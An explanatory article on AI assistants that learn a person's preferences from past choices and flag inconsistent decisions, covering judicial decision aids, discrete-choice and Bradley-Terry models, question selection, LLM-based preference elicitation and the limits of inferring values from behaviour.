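# AI assistants that learn a person's preferences and point out inconsistent decisions

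## What these assistants are and where the idea came from

AI assistants that point out inconsistent decisions infer what a person values from their choices, compare new decisions with those values, and show the person any conflicts. The person still makes the final decision. Economists have proposed such assistants for judges and office workers, and others have outlined versions for everyday life. Researchers have tested only parts of the idea in experiments.

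Suppose Mara is choosing a flat. In March she pays €100 more a month to cut her commute by 20 minutes. In June she refuses to pay an extra €60 a month for the same saving. An assistant with both decisions on file could show her this message: "In March you paid €100 more a month to save 20 minutes, and today you turned down the same saving for €60. Do you want to look at this again?" The message leaves open which decision, if either, was a mistake.

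To prefer one option to another is to want it more when both are available. Mara's choice history is the record of her past decisions and the options she had each time, since a choice reveals little unless one knows what she passed over. The preference model is the assistant's estimate of what she values, based on her choice history and other evidence, such as things she has said about herself. An inconsistency is a set of choices, or of choices and stated values, that no single preference of the form the assistant assumes can explain. Suppose the assistant assumes that 20 minutes are worth one fixed monthly sum to Mara. Her choice in March implies a sum of €100 or more, and her choice in June implies €60 or less, so no single sum fits both. A looser assumption that lets the value of her time vary could explain both choices.

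The assistant works in five steps:

1. It records what the user chose and what else was available.
2. It fits a preference model to the record.
3. When the user makes or is about to make a new decision, it checks that decision against the model and the earlier choices.
4. If it finds a conflict, it shows the conflict to the user.
5. The user keeps the decision, changes it, or corrects the model.

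Step five includes correcting the model because the assistant may have misread the March decision or may not know something about the June one. Whatever the user does next becomes part of the choice history, so the steps form a loop.

### Showing a conflict without recommending

A recommender would go further and put one flat at the top of Mara's list. An assistant that acts for her would go further still and turn the flat down on her behalf. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) places decision systems on a similar scale, ranging from people deciding with no algorithm, to receiving a prediction, to receiving a prediction and a recommendation, to a rule dictating the outcome. Mara's assistant is closest to the prediction-only setting, but it predicts Mara's own choices, whereas such algorithms usually predict an event in the world, such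 as whether a borrower will default.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, put the difference between helping and steering into a small piece of notation. Write D(X) for the choice a person makes in circumstances X, and D\*(X) for the choice the same person would make after careful thought, with all the information accessible at the time. The error is

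ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X).

People who defend revealed preference, the idea that choices show what someone wants, treat the error ε as zero or close enough. Nudges are small changes in how options are presented, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. Their designers assume that the error runs in the same direction for everyone, or at least on average. Traditional recommender systems are built on the assumption that errors average out to zero, so a good prediction of what someone will choose is also good advice.

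Ludwig and colleagues think that errors are real and differ from person to person. They want algorithms to serve as "thought partners" that bring each person closer to D\*, a target they call reflective equilibrium, after the philosopher John Rawls. Their precedent is the first run of a savings programme called Save More Tomorrow, in which workers could talk to a human financial consultant before choosing. Of the 315 workers approached, 286 wanted to. Those who met the consultant made different choices, which a single default would have hidden: 28% raised their pension contributions at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase.

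Flagging inconsistencies is one narrow way of being a thought partner. If nothing relevant changed between March and June, at least one of Mara's decisions contains some error. The assistant cannot tell which one from the two choices alone, which is a decent reason for it to ask instead of advise. Ludwig and colleagues' approach is less strict about this than the five-step loop. They care about the final decision, and would let an algorithm do much of the reflecting if the person arrived at the same considered choice.

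### Kentucky's judges and the case against recommending

Daniel Chen, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics who studies judges, proposed the "choice monitor", an AI that points out inconsistencies in people's choices and reminds them what they chose in similar cases. Much of his research is about factors that influence judges but shouldn't. For example, in *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* (2018), Chen reports that about 8% of cases on the US federal appeals courts have a dissent on average, but the likelihood rises by 5 to 6 percentage points in the quarter before a presidential election.

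One possible response is to give judges a good recommendation and ask them to follow it, and Kentucky came close to doing that. The state had scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976. From March 2011, it used twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had a verified local address or another pending case, to produce a score from 0 to 24, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. Judges saw only whether the result was low, moderate or high. That spring, nine in ten cases were rated low or moderate, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those. Later in 2011, a new law made Kentucky one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, according to The Intercept (2020). The law also recommended no money bail for low and moderate scores.

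Judges did become more lenient, but unevenly. In slides on the reform, Albright reports that they departed from the lenient recommendation more for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Chen's argument in *Incremental AI* (2023, first circulated as a working paper in 2020) relies on an earlier version of this research, Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Chen says that the algorithm by itself would have reduced disparities, but that they grew because judges paid attention to it selectively. He infers that designers should work with the motives of judges, who see themselves as moral decision-makers and care about being right and good, before asking them to take a machine's advice.

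The Kentucky findings are good evidence that advice can fail to work as intended when people choose when to follow it. They are not evidence that reminders of people's own past decisions work better, since a judge who overrides a risk score for some defendants can also dismiss a consistency alert for them.

Albright's later analysis makes the step look harder still. Because the risk scores predated the June 2011 recommendation, Albright could compare cases that received a recommendation with cases that did not, before and after the law. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the law required them to look. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Albright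 favours the explanation that a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits a crime. A reminder of a judge's own rulings gives much less protection from blame, so if that protection is why Kentucky's judges changed their decisions, a choice monitor would lack most of what made the recommendation effective.

### Chen's four stages

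Chen's alternative is to introduce AI to a decision-maker gradually, in four stages, each of which appeals to a different motive.

| Stage | What the AI does | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Support tool | Speeds up existing work, for example by prefilling forms | Self-image |
| 2. Choice monitor | Points out inconsistencies and recalls earlier choices in similar cases | Self-improvement |
| 3. Coach | Gives feedback on outcomes and highlights patterns in decisions | Self-understanding |
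| 4. Community of experts | Brings in other people's decision histories | Ego |

The order matters to Chen because he expects that people who are used to a form that fills itself in will more easily accept one that also flags questionable entries.

What fills in the form is the "predicted self", the decision that a model of the user's own past expects in the present case. Chen, in *Can AI Improve Asylum Decision-Making?*, a set of lecture slides, specifies that for judges this model should use only legally relevant features of the case. That restriction is easy to pass over and does a lot of work. The most accurate forecast of a judge would include the time of day and last night's football result. Chen wants a forecast without them, so that judges measure themselves against their own habits minus the distractions. He also expects that departing from a default prompts people to think. (Leaving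 a factor out of the model doesn't erase its traces from past rulings, though. Where a relevant feature tends to accompany an irrelevant one, the model can absorb the old bias through it.)

In the second stage described in Chen's slides, a second model uses both relevant and irrelevant features to rate which of a judge's departures from their own pattern are likely errors, and the system adds a nudge to be more attentive to those. The nudge tells judges that they are probably wrong, not only that they have been inconsistent. The model can count reversals by appeals courts as errors, but nobody reverses Mara's decisions. Most private decisions can only be compared with the person's own pattern, and a break from that pattern may be the wiser choice. Chen allows for a version of this worry. If the user has reliable private information that the system lacks, the alert would push them away from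 a good decision. He proposes a dialogue in which the system also learns from the user.

Babic, Chen and colleagues (2020) brought the same scheme to managers in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *A Better Way to Onboard AI*, which presented it as a way to win employees' trust. Its four phases are the assistant, the monitor, the coach and the teammate. The monitor forecasts what a user would decide and flags choices that depart from the user's choice history. According to INSEAD's shorter edition of the article, which has the same title, these flags are most useful when people make many decisions in a row and may be tired or distracted. The article also suggests that companies set rules for when an employee should follow the AI's instruction or refer the matter to a superior. Such a rule removes the fifth step of the loop, because employees can no longer simply look at the conflict and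 keep their decision. In the teammate phase, people and machines form a network to which both contribute expertise, but Babic, Chen and colleagues knew of no organisation that had adopted this phase.

### What courts have built and tested

Chen also leads Data and Evidence for Justice Reform, a research programme on courts within DIME, the World Bank's impact-evaluation group. In a case study in DIME's *Driving Revolutionary Ideas into Practice*, he and Manuel Ramos Maqueda match a project to each of the four stages.

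For the first stage, the team was developing a web tool that estimates an applicant's chance of asylum in the United States from nationality, hearing location and judge. It is meant for asylum seekers and their advocates rather than judges. The second-stage project, an app also still in development, comes closest to a choice monitor. The app would use a judge's written decisions to estimate how that judge would decide a similar case, show that estimate alongside peers' decisions, and identify past cases the judge would probably decide differently if given the chance. It could also alter the facts of an old case to show which changes would have changed the outcome. For the fourth stage, the team was prototyping a platform on which mediators in Peru's free legal-aid centres could track their own performance and rate one another's advice.

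Only the third-stage project, in Chile, had gone through a randomised trial. The team and Chile's Department of Institutional Development built an online platform with figures such as average case duration, the share of cases cleared and the share of hearings that took place. They then compared courts that received emails, feedback or both with a control group. DIME reports that behaviour changed and productivity improved. The recipients were court managers, who saw how their court compared with its peers. The result supports performance feedback with some social comparison, but the trial did not test telling people that two of their own decisions conflicted, as in showing Mara her March decision.

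*Can AI Help Courts be Fair and Just?*, a later set of slides by Chen that cites work from 2024, still includes the predicted self among his group's tools. The nationwide trial in the slides covers all 123 court stations in Kenya, but it tests a one-page summary of the main sources of delay at each court. Where the summary came with a measure to hold the court accountable, adjournments fell by about 20%. Like the Chilean trial, it does not show whether judges who see an inconsistency in past rulings will rule differently.

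### From judges to everyday decisions

*Design Sketches*, a rough research note published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, has the same aim without the courtroom. It outlines five tools to help people make decisions they would endorse on reflection, two of which overlap with Chen's monitor and coach. "Reflection scaffolding" is an AI coach that mostly listens, asks questions, and helps users separate what they want from what they think they should want. A "guardian angel" runs in the background of email, chat and documents and steps in when a user is about to do something risky, wasteful, unkind or at odds with their stated values. Its interventions range from a faint visual cue to an explicit warning.

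Chen's monitor compares a judge's decisions with the judge's own record, while a guardian angel would compare users' behaviour with what they say they care about and watch for signs of fatigue or hurry. That makes it useful to people who want to change their habits. Someone who sends an angry email every week, for example, is acting consistently with their record. A guardian angel also leaves more to the designer's judgement, because somebody has to define "unkind". Forethought acknowledges that there are closely related tools, "fallen angels", that constrain or manipulate people's choices, and the dispute over autonomy begins with these tools. Forethought is fairly optimistic about feasibility and sees no component of a guardian angel as obviously out of reach, though it expects a major software project and doubts that users would put up with one that was often wrong. One modest first version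 it suggests is a plug-in that catches heated emails before they are sent.

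## How an assistant infers values from choices

Mara's assistant can build its preference model from her past choices, from longer sequences of actions, from answers to questions, or from descriptions in her own words. Several of these methods use the same mathematics to turn scores into probabilities.

### Scores, weights and probabilities

Economists call it the logit model. The assistant describes each option by a few features, in this case monthly rent and commuting time, and gives each feature a weight. An option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. When someone chooses between A and B, the chance of choosing A is

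P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B))).

When options A and B have equal scores, the probability that the person chooses A is 0.5. It rises to about 0.88 when A leads by 2 points and to about 0.98 when A leads by 4.

Suppose the assistant's weights for Mara are −1 for every €100 of rent and −0.8 for every 10 minutes of commuting. Both are negative because she prefers less of each. In March, the more expensive flat loses 1 point for its extra €100 and gains 1.6 points for the 20 minutes it saves, so it scores 0.6 points higher than the cheaper one. The formula gives a probability of about 0.65 that Mara will pay the extra rent, so a refusal would not be very surprising.

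A single weight means little, but the ratio of two weights gives a trade-off. If 10 minutes lower Mara's score for an option by 0.8 points and €100 a month lowers it by 1 point, then 10 minutes are worth €80 a month to her and 20 minutes are worth €160. *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general rule that willingness to pay is a ratio of weights. The ratio is unreliable when the data barely constrain the weight on money, because dividing by a number that could be close to zero can produce almost any answer. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) call this a substantive problem with the standard approach, though other researchers dispute their argument. Either way, an assistant that has a record of only one decision should give Mara a range rather than a single price.

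The overall size of the weights has a separate meaning. If the assistant doubles both weights, 20 minutes are still worth €160, but the lead in March grows to 1.2 points and the probability rises to 0.77. Larger weights describe a more predictable person. (The weights in the example are rather small. They give Mara only a 0.73 chance of choosing the cheaper of two flats that differ by €100 and in nothing else.)

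*Logit* (Train, 2003) divides an option's value to the chooser into a part that the researcher can calculate, once the weights are known, and a part that the researcher cannot see and therefore treats as random. On this account, the probability of 0.65 reflects what the assistant cannot see, rather than chance in how Mara decides. She may know exactly why she took the more expensive flat. Perhaps it had a balcony, which the assistant's data did not include.

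According to Train, Luce derived the model's formula in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities, and McFadden completed the link to unobserved value in 1974. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden describes starting from a population whose tastes vary, so that a change in price leads some people to switch options. An assistant applies this population model to one person. The random part then has to cover missing features, passing moods and mistakes, and the assistant can't tell from choices alone which of them affected a given choice.

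The formula extends to longer lists of options. The assistant divides the exponential of each option's score by the sum of the exponentials for the whole list. This keeps one of Luce's assumptions, that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of the others. The assumption can fail in a flat search. If the landlord of the cheaper flat lists an identical flat next door, Mara's predicted probability of taking the more expensive one falls from 0.65 to 0.48, although a second copy of a flat she was already inclined to reject should hardly matter to her. An assistant that used this version of the model without grouping similar listings could mistake an ordinary choice for a surprising one.

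The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, applies the same idea to pairs. Each item has a positive strength p, and the chance that item i beats item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* shows that writing each strength as the exponential of a score turns this expression into the logit formula. Developers of language models use the Bradley-Terry model to learn from people's choices between two answers. They train a reward model to score answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* describes this training as fitting a logit model in which the options are pieces of behaviour.

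The basic Bradley-Terry model gives each flat its own score, so it can't predict Mara's choices about a flat she has never compared with another. A model with weights on rent and commuting time can score a flat that has just come on the market. Reward models can also score new answers, because a neural network calculates the score from the answer's text.

Both versions assume a kind of consistency. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment (2026)* lists two assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, that only differences in scores matter and that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also tend to prefer A to C. People violate both in practice. This is awkward for an assistant meant to find inconsistencies, because no set of scores can represent a person who really does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model will treat at least one of those choices as noise.

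### Learning from one decision

If the assistant has a record of many choices, it can use maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make those choices most probable. This method fails with only the March decision, because every increase in the commute weight makes Mara's choice more probable, so the best-fitting weight is infinite.

Bayesian updating avoids this by starting from a belief about the weights and revising it after each choice. Keep the rent weight at −1 and suppose that the size of the commute weight is either 0.8 or 0.4 per 10 minutes, with even odds. If it is 0.8, Mara had a 0.65 chance of paying. If it is 0.4, the dearer flat trailed by 0.2 points and she had a 0.45 chance. She paid, so the probability of the larger weight becomes

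(0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 0.59.

That is only slightly above 0.5, because a renter who cares half as much about commuting would still have paid almost half the time. A real assistant would assign probabilities to many possible weights, including different weights on rent, but the calculation would work the same way.

The even odds were arbitrary. An assistant with other users can choose better starting odds based on what those users are like. One common method gives each person their own weights and assumes that the weights come from a shared distribution, which the assistant estimates from everyone's choices. Suppose a quarter of other renters have the larger commute weight and the rest have the smaller. The assistant then starts with a probability of 0.25 that Mara has the larger weight, and her March decision raises it to about 0.32. She would have to make the same choice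 four times in total before the larger weight became the more likely one.

Using other users' choices to estimate Mara's preferences works well when she resembles those users. If she doesn't, the early preference model mostly describes other people. This affects the predicted self, because the assistant may tell Mara that a choice is unlike her when it is actually unlike what other renters choose. The group's influence fades as her own history grows.

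A cruder approach fits one set of weights to everybody. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that when people differ, this can act as a hidden rule for combining their preferences, and can give them reasons to report their preferences strategically. A simpler problem for a personal assistant is that the resulting weights may not describe any one person's preferences.

### Choosing the next question

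The assistant can ask Mara about a made-up choice instead of waiting for her to rent another flat. Some made-up choices are much more informative than others.

A standard way to rank questions is by expected information gain. Let θ stand for the unknown weights, x for a question and y for its answer. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The expected gain is the present uncertainty about the weights minus the average uncertainty after hearing the answer:

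gain(x) = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ given y).

The assistant in the earlier example, which started with even odds, now gives the larger commute weight a probability of 0.59. It has three questions to choose from.

| Question for Mara | Chance of yes if the weight is 0.8 | Chance of yes if it is 0.4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you take a flat that is €100 cheaper, with the same commute? | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 bits |
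| Would you pay €100 more to save 20 minutes? | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.03 bits |
| Would you pay €240 more to save 40 minutes? | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.10 bits |

The question about rent alone is useless because Mara would give the same answer under both hypotheses. Repeating the March choice helps a little. The best of the three questions sets the price at €240 a month, midway between the €320 and €160 that 40 minutes would be worth to her under the two hypotheses. A yes would raise the probability of the larger weight from 0.59 to 0.76, and a no would lower it to 0.39. But Mara can answer yes without paying €240 a month, so her answer is weaker evidence than a signed lease. The formula doesn't account for this unless the assistant allows for more noise in hypothetical choices.

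*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to questions in ordinary language. A language model produces a varied set of hypotheses about what the user has in mind, and the system discards those that contradict earlier answers. The model then proposes several questions, and the system asks the one with the highest estimated gain.

In one illustration, a player of 20 Questions has to guess a famous person. Asking whether the person is European has an expected information gain of 0.80 bits, because the remaining candidates split fairly evenly and the answer for each is clear. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an expected gain of only 0.01 bits, because the answer would be hard to predict even if the player knew who the person was. An assistant that simply asked about whatever it was least sure of would waste questions in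 this way.

In tests on 20 Questions, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with asking the language model for questions directly. Choudhury and colleagues also report better film recommendations, a task closer to Mara's. The step that discards contradictory hypotheses was important because even GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, often suggested hypotheses that didn't fit answers it had already received. It also became overconfident too early, and both problems got worse as the conversation went on. These problems matter for a choice monitor, because a system that loses track of Mara's earlier answers would be unreliable at telling her when she has contradicted one.

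### Inferring goals from sequences of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals, represented as rewards, by finding which ones would make sense of a whole sequence of actions. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system is given rewards and learns how to act. The whole sequence matters because some actions make little sense by themselves. Suppose Mara takes a tram across the city at 8 a.m. to time the journey from a flat she might rent. A model that considered only this trip might conclude that she enjoys trams.

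A common version uses the logit formula again, with long-run value in place of the immediate score. In situation s, the probability of action a is

P(a in s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the reward from taking the action now plus the reward the person can expect afterwards, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. The assistant looks for the reward weights that make the observed sequence most probable. Suppose the early trip costs Mara 0.5 points of comfort, and staying in bed scores 0. Judged by its immediate reward, the trip has a probability of 0.38. If she expects it to lead to a better choice of flat worth 0.9 points, its long-run value is 0.4 and the probability rises to 0.60.

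Economists estimate similar models under the name dynamic discrete choice. An assistant can use this approach without asking Mara any questions, but it needs a detailed log of what she did and has to know what she thought each step would lead to. If she wrongly believed that the tram ran every five minutes, an assistant working from the real timetable would draw the wrong conclusion about her goals.

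### Asking in words

All these methods require the designer to decide in advance which features count, and the designer may overlook some, such as whether there is a balcony. Conversation gets around this because people can bring up considerations the designer left out.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) named this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. A language model interviews the user, and a language model then reads the transcript and predicts the user's decisions in new cases. The researchers used GPT-4 for both steps and tried three styles of interview, in which GPT-4 either made up examples for the user to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones.

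They tested GATE with 388 participants in three domains:

- which online articles a person would like to read,
- when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread,
- which email addresses a piece of software should accept as valid.

Each participant spent up to five minutes on one method in one domain. Some talked to GPT-4, and others wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. For the articles, two other groups labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged new cases. The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 had assigned to each person's answers and how quickly its predictions improved during the five minutes.

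GATE predicted people's answers better than GPT-4 given no information about them, though for email addresses only the made-up examples gave a statistically significant gain. GATE beat the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons of final predictions, and in 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in every comparison, but the study was too small to be conclusive about moral reasoning. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less.

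These results are encouraging but not overwhelming, with only 20 to 30 people for each method in each domain. In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with people's written paragraphs than with no information. The researchers say this may be noise, but they also found that some people's descriptions didn't match their judgements. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and then accepted one ending in .edu, most likely because they hadn't thought of universities when writing the description. A stated value can conflict with a choice because the statement was incomplete, so an assistant that takes such statements literally will find false contradictions.

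Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. They compared the answers of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had written paragraphs, and found no shift. The check covers only one short conversation, and the task did not require GPT-4 to comment on anyone's consistency.

GATE relies on the language model's existing ability to ask good questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask better ones. They started with complete profiles of people's taste in films, which a language model had written from ratings on the site MovieLens. They removed one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and paired each piece with a question that would recover it. A small model, Gemma 7B, then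 learned to reverse the process. It started with an empty profile and asked first about broad matters such as genre and decade, then about directors and visual style, and later about humour and atmosphere.

The test allowed up to ten questions and compared the rebuilt profile with the original. Training raised the score on ROUGE, a measure of overlapping words, from 0.40 to 0.68, and on BLEU, a similar measure, from 0.28 to 0.49. The best version collected most of the broad information in the first five questions.

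A second language model played the user and answered questions by looking things up in the profile. This simulated user has a complete set of preferences before the conversation starts and never contradicts itself, so it is a poor stand-in for Mara. In their own study, Li and colleagues found that simulated people matched real participants fairly well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions. The training result therefore shows that a small model can learn to ask for information in a sensible order, but not whether real people's answers would predict their later choices.

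The methods place very different demands on the user:

| Method | What the user provides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Logit model fitted to past choices | Nothing new, if the record includes the options they turned down | Short histories and missing features |
| Questions ranked by expected information gain | A few answers, often about made-up choices | Answering is cheaper than choosing |
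| Inverse reinforcement learning | A log of their actions, step by step | The assistant must know what they expected to happen |
| GATE | About five minutes of conversation | People describe their preferences incompletely |
| Trained questioner (Montazeralghaem and colleagues) | Up to ten answers | Tests used only simulated users |

Li and colleagues treat the choice of method as a tradeoff between predicting accurately and saving the user time and effort. For Mara, it makes sense to combine her choice history with a short conversation. Using the history requires no extra effort from her, and the conversation could explain the choices that the assistant has trouble interpreting.

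Answering questions has drawbacks besides the effort, however. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, including choosing a flat in Chicago. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before recommending anything. Each person worked through three decisions. One of the three recommendations met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, a recommendation could match how someone wanted to view a flat but suggest a time when they were unavailable.

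The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and were more likely to accept them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so asking users how much they trusted it would not have revealed the problem.

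The recommendations in that half of the experiment were also tailored to people's answers, so some of the effect may come from the better fit rather than the questions. The participants also didn't have to live in the flat. Still, the result raises a concern about an assistant like Mara's, because the last step of its loop relies on her to notice when the preference model is wrong. Asking her about commuting could make the model more accurate but also make her less likely to catch its remaining errors.

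### When the evidence leaves a preference open

Even a good series of questions leaves some preferences unsettled. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, distinguish between lacking information about what people want and facing a problem that has no solution, however much one knows. They found that leading language models systematically fail to tell which problems have a determined answer, even when the models only have to check a proposed one.

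An assistant doesn't need to ask about everything it doesn't know. Suppose it still can't tell whether Mara's commute weight is 0.8 or 0.4, so that 10 minutes are worth either €80 or €40 a month to her. If a flat costs €30 a month more and saves 10 minutes, she should prefer it under either weight, so the assistant can predict her choice without asking. If the flat costs €70 more, her preference depends on which weight is correct, and a question is worthwhile. If every flat on the market is above her budget, learning more about her commute won't help, and she will have to change one of her requirements.

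*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for what an assistant should do when it is uncertain about a person's preferences. The assistant considers every preference that fits the evidence and finds the acceptable actions under each. If at least one action is acceptable under all of them, it should act. If each preference has acceptable actions but none is common to all, it should ask the question that decides between the preferences. If no action satisfies the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

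The rule can favour different questions from expected information gain. A question may reveal a lot about Mara's weights without affecting which flat she should take. Asking it would waste her time today, though the answer might still help a choice monitor interpret her later decisions. Under the rule, even a very unlikely preference can be enough to require a question, whereas an assistant that uses probabilities could decide that a small chance of being wrong doesn't justify an interruption.

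The researchers tested language models on 4,320 problems about choosing flats, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people into stable pairs. The problems came in similar-looking pairs. One problem in each pair could be solved with the information given, while the other required asking a question or changing a requirement. In the preference problems, a single missing comparison left two possibilities, much like Mara's two weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of cases and was right on both problems in 85.56% of pairs. The problems about flats and meetings were among the easier ones.

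Of Astra's 321 errors, 303 came on problems where it already had enough information to act, as did 468 of the 551 errors made by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both models were good at recognising when they needed to step in, but much worse at recognising when they didn't. If that carries over to personal assistants, Mara's would probably ask unnecessary questions more often than it would miss necessary ones, and Zheng and colleagues' experiment gives reason not to assume those extra questions are harmless.

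Clearer instructions were part of the remedy. On a sample of 2,160 of the same problems, Astra's accuracy rose from 92.59% to 94.58% when the instructions spelled out what a complete answer had to contain. It reached 97.59% when Astra also had to give supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. For Mara's assistant, that would mean working out which flat she should prefer at each weight before deciding whether to ask her anything.

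## Why choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The logit model can turn choices into values only because it assumes that mistakes are random and that people pick a better option more often than a worse one. But many mistakes aren't random. Someone who wants to save money but orders a takeaway every evening makes the same mistake each time. A logit model fitted to those choices would show a preference for takeaways over savings, and another month of the same choices would only strengthen that conclusion.

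An assistant that tries to estimate a person's mistakes along with their values can't determine both from choices alone, however many it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann split the source of behaviour in two. The reward function R scores every action in every situation and represents what the person values. The planner p represents how the person turns values into action, including their skill, habits and biases. Together they produce the policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

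p(R) = π.

An assistant observes π and has to infer R. This is like having to name one of two numbers when told only that they add up to 12. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the assistant already has a complete description of π, to give it the best chance. It can then predict every choice the person will ever make, so watching for longer adds nothing.

Any values at all are possible, because for every R there is some planner that turns it into π. Three explanations fit anyone:

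- The person is perfectly rational and values exactly what they did. R is 1 for the action they take in each situation and 0 for all others.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational. They have the opposite values and always choose what is worst by their own standards.
- The person values nothing and follows fixed habits. R is 0 everywhere.

If Mara is perfectly rational in this sense, she was right about both flats and the assistant has nothing to point out. If she is anti-rational, she was wrong both times. If she only has habits, neither decision can be right or wrong. All three explanations predict her choices equally well, so an assistant could predict them perfectly and still be completely wrong about what she wants.

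Acting on a guess is risky too. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does on someone's behalf, some reward function it can't rule out would make the loss at least half the worst possible. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no claim about what ought to be follows from facts alone.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Nobody seriously thinks Mara is anti-rational. Scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to far-fetched ones, a rule known as Occam's razor, and one might expect it to work here.

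Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour can generate that behaviour in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. But a few more lines of code are enough to turn that program into any of the three odd explanations. For the perfectly rational person, the extra lines give a score of 1 to whatever the person does and then pick the action with the highest score. The odd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits can be.

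A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which decisions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. One of their examples is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include many details like that. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that with one another and sometimes with their earlier selves.

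A second part of the argument doesn't depend on that step. If you reverse both the values and the planner in any sensible explanation, the reversals cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. The new description is barely longer than the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls with a hand that loses only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens. She may want to win Bob's money and call because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confident play has convinced her that he has the tens. She makes the same choice in both cases, although her values are opposite. An observer could tell the cases apart by inspecting how she reached the decision, if they knew what each part of her reasoning stood for.

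The result is limited because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is just the character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages by requiring a few basic operations to be short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

People regularly judge whether others have made a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An assistant can't learn these assumptions from observation alone, so its designer has to add some.

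### Opposite advice about the same flat

More ordinary explanations can conflict just as much. Suppose Mara's bank account was full in March and nearly empty in June, and that her balance consistently affects what she will pay to save time. She will pay up to €110 a month to save 20 minutes when the account is full, but only up to €55 when it is nearly empty. Two explanations fit all of these choices.

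| | 20 minutes are worth €110 to her, and an empty account makes rent feel twice as high as it is | 20 minutes are worth €55 to her, and a full account makes rent feel half as high as it is |
|---|---|---|
| March: paid €100 | Right | Mistake |
| June: refused to pay €60 | Mistake | Right |
| Advice in June | Take the flat | Turn it down |

Each explanation has one value and one distortion, so neither is simpler. If the assistant watched Mara choose between flats a hundred more times, it could measure the two limits more precisely, but it still wouldn't know which one reflected how much she values her time. She may also have made no mistake, if an extra €60 of rent matters more to her when she has little money.

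### Building biases into the model

One response is to specify in advance which mistakes people make, then estimate how strong they are. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that is strongest over short delays. A reward that arrives after a delay of d is multiplied by

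1 / (1 + kd),

where a larger k means more impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. Seen from a month away, however, $110 after 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 after 30 days as $3.23. The person plans to wait for the larger sum and changes their mind when the day comes.

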